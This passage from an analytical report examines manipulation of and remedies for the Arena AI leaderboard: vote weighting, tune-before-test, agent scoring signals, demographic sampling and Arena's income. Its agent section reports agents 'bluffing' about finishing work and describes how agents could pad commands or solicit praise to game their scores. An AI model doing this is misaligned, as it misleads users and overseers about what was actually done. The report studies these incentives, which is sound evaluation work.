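Fleisig and colleagues want to make it harder to raise a model's rank by adding copies of other models. They propose a voting rule from Nauru, another Pacific island country. Under Kiribati's Borda count, each extra candidate can add a full point to a rival's total. In Nauru, a voter's first choice gets one point, the second gets half a point, the third gets a third, and so on. Extra weak candidates make little difference under this harmonic rule, and political scientists have found the usual tactics far less effective in Nauru.

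Arena's voters compare only two answers, so they never provide a full ranking. Fleisig and colleagues therefore make one ranking from everybody's votes, according to how the models do head to head. They give the model in place r the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r

and multiply its wins by that weight before calculating Bradley-Terry scores. If β is 0, every win counts fully, as it does now. If β is 0.75, a win counts fully for the first model, 0.625 for the second and about a third for the tenth.

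They then repeated their test of added copies on the same 55 models. The last column shows their measure of agreement with the ordinary ranking, converted to a number of model pairs out of 1,485.

| β | Largest gain | Average gain | Pairs in a different order from the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | about 19 |
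| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75 because it nearly halves the largest gain, although it slightly raises the average gain. A value of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it reduces both the largest and average gains and changes fewer pairs. Full harmonic weighting is worse than 0.75 in every column, probably because it relies most heavily on the first ranking, which added copies can also affect. For example, adding ten copies of a model that beats Birch but loses to Aspen gives Aspen ten more models it can beat.

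The weights also distort the scores. If two leading models split their battles evenly and β is 0.75, the model initially ranked first gets full credit for each win, while the other gets 0.625. The weighted result is about 62% to 38%, a lead of 82 points between models that voters like equally. Arena could still publish the order, but people could no longer convert the scores into win rates. A tiny difference in the initial ranking would also become very hard to reverse.

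Fleisig and colleagues tested this defence only against added models. To counter chosen prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that nobody could raise a model's rank by asking thousands of questions in Croatian. But equal weights could let someone change the ranking with a handful of planted votes in a rare language. The 100,000 votes in their data covered about 40 languages, so if every language counted equally, one vote in a language with only 20 battles would have as much influence as 125 average votes do now.

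### Tune-before-test

Some developers train a model specifically for a test, which can raise its score without making it much better at anything else. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the organisers give every model the same extra training on material similar to the test before comparing them. This removes much of the advantage a model gains from having been trained for the test beforehand.

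Chen and colleagues treat a leaderboard as a game between developers, each of whom can pay for extra training. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could do better by changing its own choice alone. Under their assumptions, the only possible equilibrium is one where nobody does any extra training, and it exists only if, for every place r below first,

cost of overtaking the model above ≥ reward for place r − 1 − reward for place r

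On Arena's software leaderboard, one point separated first from second in November 2026. If first place is worth much more than second, overtaking the leader is likely to earn a developer more than it costs. Someone will then do it, the overtaken developer will want to respond, and the contest is unlikely to settle.

When every model has been given the same training, a model needs more extra training to overtake another, because each further step helps less than the one before. Chen and colleagues tested this with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, just 18 extra training steps could change the order of two models. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have taken at least 384,668. That figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to much shorter runs, so the exact number is unreliable, but the increase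 is very large.

Giving every model the same training before ranking it would be hard on Arena. The site can't train a closed model without its developer's help, and the text leaderboard has over 400 models. It is also unclear what the training should contain. Winogrande questions have right answers, so practising on them makes a model better at finding those answers. If Arena trained every model on past votes, each would get better at pleasing voters, including by catering to any taste voters have for flattery or irrelevant references. The ranking would then compare specially trained copies that nobody can use, much like the version of Maverick that Meta entered on Arena.

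Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is costly and can make it hard to distinguish what a model can already do from how quickly it learns. The method seems better suited to tests with known answers.

### Scoring agents by users' reactions

Arena's agent leaderboard avoids some of the problems of quick votes, because people give agents real tasks and can see whether the work is good. Arena assigns the main model to each session at random, so if one model's users complain more, it is unlikely to be because the model attracts harder tasks or people who complain more readily (Arena, 2026). In one week, people gave the agents 160,480 tasks, and the most common was writing code.

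The leaderboard began in June 2026 with five signals. Two came directly from users, who could press a button to approve or disapprove of the work and often praised it or complained about it in their messages. A third measured whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. The other two measured how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist. Arena calculates how much better or worse than average each model does on each signal, then averages the results.

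Within four months, Arena redefined two of these signals because they did not reward agents for avoiding mistakes. An agent that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 could outscore one that made two and fixed one. Since September 30, Arena has judged every reply it can, so getting something right the first time counts. On October 12, it made a similar change to the signal for failed commands, which had ignored sessions with no failures. Arena explained both changes publicly. In November, it updated its signals again and introduced an overall Agent Arena Index.

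The new definitions create new targets for gaming. The command signal now measures failures per command, so an agent with two failures in ten commands could halve its failure rate by adding ten trivial commands that are sure to work. The language model Arena uses to judge whether each command failed may or may not detect this padding. Praise is even easier to game, since an agent can encourage it with a cheerful summary of its work.

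Agents can also win approval by presenting partly finished work as complete. Arena reports that this sometimes happens and calls it "bluffing". A user who doesn't check the work may press the approval button, just as a hurried voter may choose an answer with irrelevant references. The user will probably find out later, but perhaps not until after the session.

The Alignment Index, which Arena launched on October 8, 2026, addresses this more directly. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions on failures such as unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished work. Bluffing might improve an agent's approval rate, but should lower the agent's place on this index if Arena detects it. Developers could respond by making agents more honest or by making their failures harder to detect, and the index alone couldn't show which they had done.

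The index may also have too little data to compare rare failures, since the average model has only about 3,300 sessions. An agent that does something dangerous once in every 1,000 sessions would produce about three cases on average, and two equally safe models could easily have one case and five. The index can estimate common failures much better.

A shared set of signals might also make agents more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a common evaluation can lead developers to invest in the same abilities, even though competition would otherwise encourage them to specialise. Separate leaderboards for different tasks could reduce this effect, while an overall index could strengthen it if companies care mainly about that number.

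### Sampling voters by demographic group

Arena's voters are whoever visits the site, and they may not resemble chatbot users in general. Prolific, which recruits people for paid research, runs an alternative called HUMAINE that selects judges by age, ethnicity and political views. In its first large study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models in longer conversations, and Prolific weighted the results to match census data.

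The weighting can change which model wins. Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer model A to model B, but only 45% of older people do. On a site where 80% of voters are under 35, A gets 57% of the votes and wins. In a population where 30% are under 35, it gets 49.5% and loses. Prolific found that age was the main demographic source of disagreement about the models, so the makeup of the crowd seems to matter.

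Recruiting known participants also makes it harder for one person to plant thousands of votes. But paid judges may care less about the answers than people who came with a question of their own. Representative sampling doesn't correct mistakes that all groups make. If young and old voters both trust an answer with irrelevant references, weighting their votes correctly only gives a more accurate measure of that shared error. Prolific makes money by recruiting people for studies, so, like Surge AI, it has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes.

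### Income from the companies Arena ranks

Arena earns money from some of the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue, meaning recent income scaled up to a full year, had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than triple the December figure. Customers pay for what they use instead of a fixed subscription, so a dissatisfied company could quickly stop paying.

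TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* describes Arena as backed by the companies it ranks, and raises the question of whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. None of those three is among the investors Arena named when it raised $150 million, which were mostly venture capital firms. Arena is still indirectly connected to Anthropic, because one of those firms, Lightspeed, has invested in both.

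The founders describe their position as "structural neutrality". Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, says in *$100M in eight months* that users' votes help sustain a "free and independent platform" and that Arena evaluates AI companies' models openly. The design partly supports this defence, because voters don't know whether the models they are judging come from paying customers, and Arena applies one published formula to all models.

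However, Arena could favour its customers without changing any votes. It decides how many private variants it has room for, how often each model appears, when to retire a model and which ranking visitors see first. Large developers benefit most from unlimited private testing and are also likely to be the biggest customers. Arena allowed private testing before it sold evaluations, so the income can't explain why the practice began, but it gives the company a reason not to restrict private testing.

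There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a model's score or rank. Arena could help outsiders check for favouritism by publishing a list of its customers, the dates they started paying and the number of private variants each one tested. Outsiders could then see whether a company's models appeared more often, or whether it ran more private tests, after it became a customer.
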